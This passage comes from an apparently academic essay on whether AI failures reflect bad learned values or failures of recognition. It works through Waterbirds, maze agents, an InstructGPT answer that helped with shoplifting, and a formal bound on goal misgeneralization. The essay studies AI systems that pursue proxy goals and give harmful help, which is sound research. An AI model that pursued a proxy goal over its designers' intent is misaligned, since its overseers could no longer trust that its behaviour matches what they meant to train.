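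Whether a patient has a collapsed lung is a factual question, and the training data probably included labeled cases without chest drains. The worn joints come closer to a question of values, since "abnormal" may depend on what a doctor considers worth reporting, but the labels seem to have settled how to classify them.

**Waterbirds.** The network responded consistently to both bird and background, and if no training photographs mismatch the two, the labels could refer to either. Someone who knows about birds will group ducks together wherever they stand, but a good model of the world also includes forests and lakes, so knowledge only partly favors the intended concept. The original version of Waterbirds fails the third condition because its few mismatched photographs show that the labels refer to the bird.

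Most agents in the maze clearly preferred one object, and no fact about mazes determines which object they should go to. I put "mostly" for recognition because an agent that relies on the green grid can hardly detect a red line, so its choice of the gem may partly reflect what it can see.

HappyFaces is a benchmark, so whether it meets the first two conditions depends on the program being tested. Recognizing smiles and reading words perfectly would not be enough for a program to determine whether the labels refer to the face or the word.

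In the maze and faces cases, the designers already know the answer or could easily choose one. These cases are therefore evidence about how a system handles a choice between known concepts, but not about what it would do with the copy of a mind, where the designers may not have a concept that covers the case.

We can't tell from one InstructGPT answer how systematic the model's behavior was, and its raters may have rewarded advice on shoplifting. The fourth condition does hold, because a model couldn't work out whether to help with shoplifting just by knowing more about it.

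The case of speciesist statements fails the third condition because the models had probably read a lot about meat and leather. Their verdicts may show which attitudes they absorbed rather than how they extended a standard to something new.

**Unfamiliar topics of harm.** Nobody tested whether the safety classifiers understood the requests they misjudged, and the data sets differed in their standards. Some errors could come from ignorance of what a request would lead to, so the last condition holds only for the other errors.

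### Failing to recognize a person

Someone could object that these conditions dismiss the failures that matter most in practice. Even a system with good values can't protect a person it can't recognize. A self-driving car that doesn't detect a pedestrian in a wheelchair may injure her just as badly as one that detects her but doesn't count her as someone to avoid.

The objection is right about the harm, and recognition failures may well cause more accidents today than bad standards do. But the two cars need different repairs. The first might need more pictures of wheelchairs or a better camera, while more pictures might not help the second if it already detects her perfectly. The first car's failure is important evidence about its safety, but it doesn't show how the car would treat her if it could detect her.

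This objection has a harder version, because "person" is partly a moral concept. A system might know every physical fact about the copy of a mind and still not classify it as a person. This would look like a failure of recognition, but it could meet all four conditions. Researchers should therefore apply the first condition by asking whether the system knows the relevant facts, without requiring it to use the right moral word.

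### Is complete correlation too artificial?

The opposite objection is that the cases that do meet the conditions are toy examples. In real training data, two cues seldom agree on every example, and the system could learn what its designers want from even a few exceptions.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, showed that a few exceptions may not be enough. They considered a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a *proxy goal*, one that leads to the right behavior in most training mazes. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which the two goals come apart, and let the score in each maze lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in these, so its average loss is

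$$\text{loss} \le (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 = \alpha .$$

Real training rarely finds the best possible behavior. If it can stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score, it can produce a mouse with the wrong goal whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of training mazes in which the cheese is not in the corner. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the mazes and training gets within 0.02 of the best score, a mouse that always goes to the corner scores well enough. The same mouse would do badly if the cheese were usually elsewhere after training.

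The proof shows only that training could produce such a mouse. In CoinRun, moving the coin on just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure. But in their own experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training on random mazes did produce goal misgeneralization. Training that prioritized the mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score was more robust, though it didn't always prevent the problem.

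That alternative requires a reliable reward in the unusual mazes, which means someone has to know that the mouse should go to the cheese. With a new kind of moral case, people may disagree about the right answer or never have considered it, so the problem carries over from toy cases more easily than this remedy does.

The specific rule that a toy system learns carries over least to language models. Some maze agents' preferences, for example, seem to have depended on how images store colour. We can't infer from this whether a language model trained on cases of cruelty to dogs, cats and horses would apply the same standard to ferrets.
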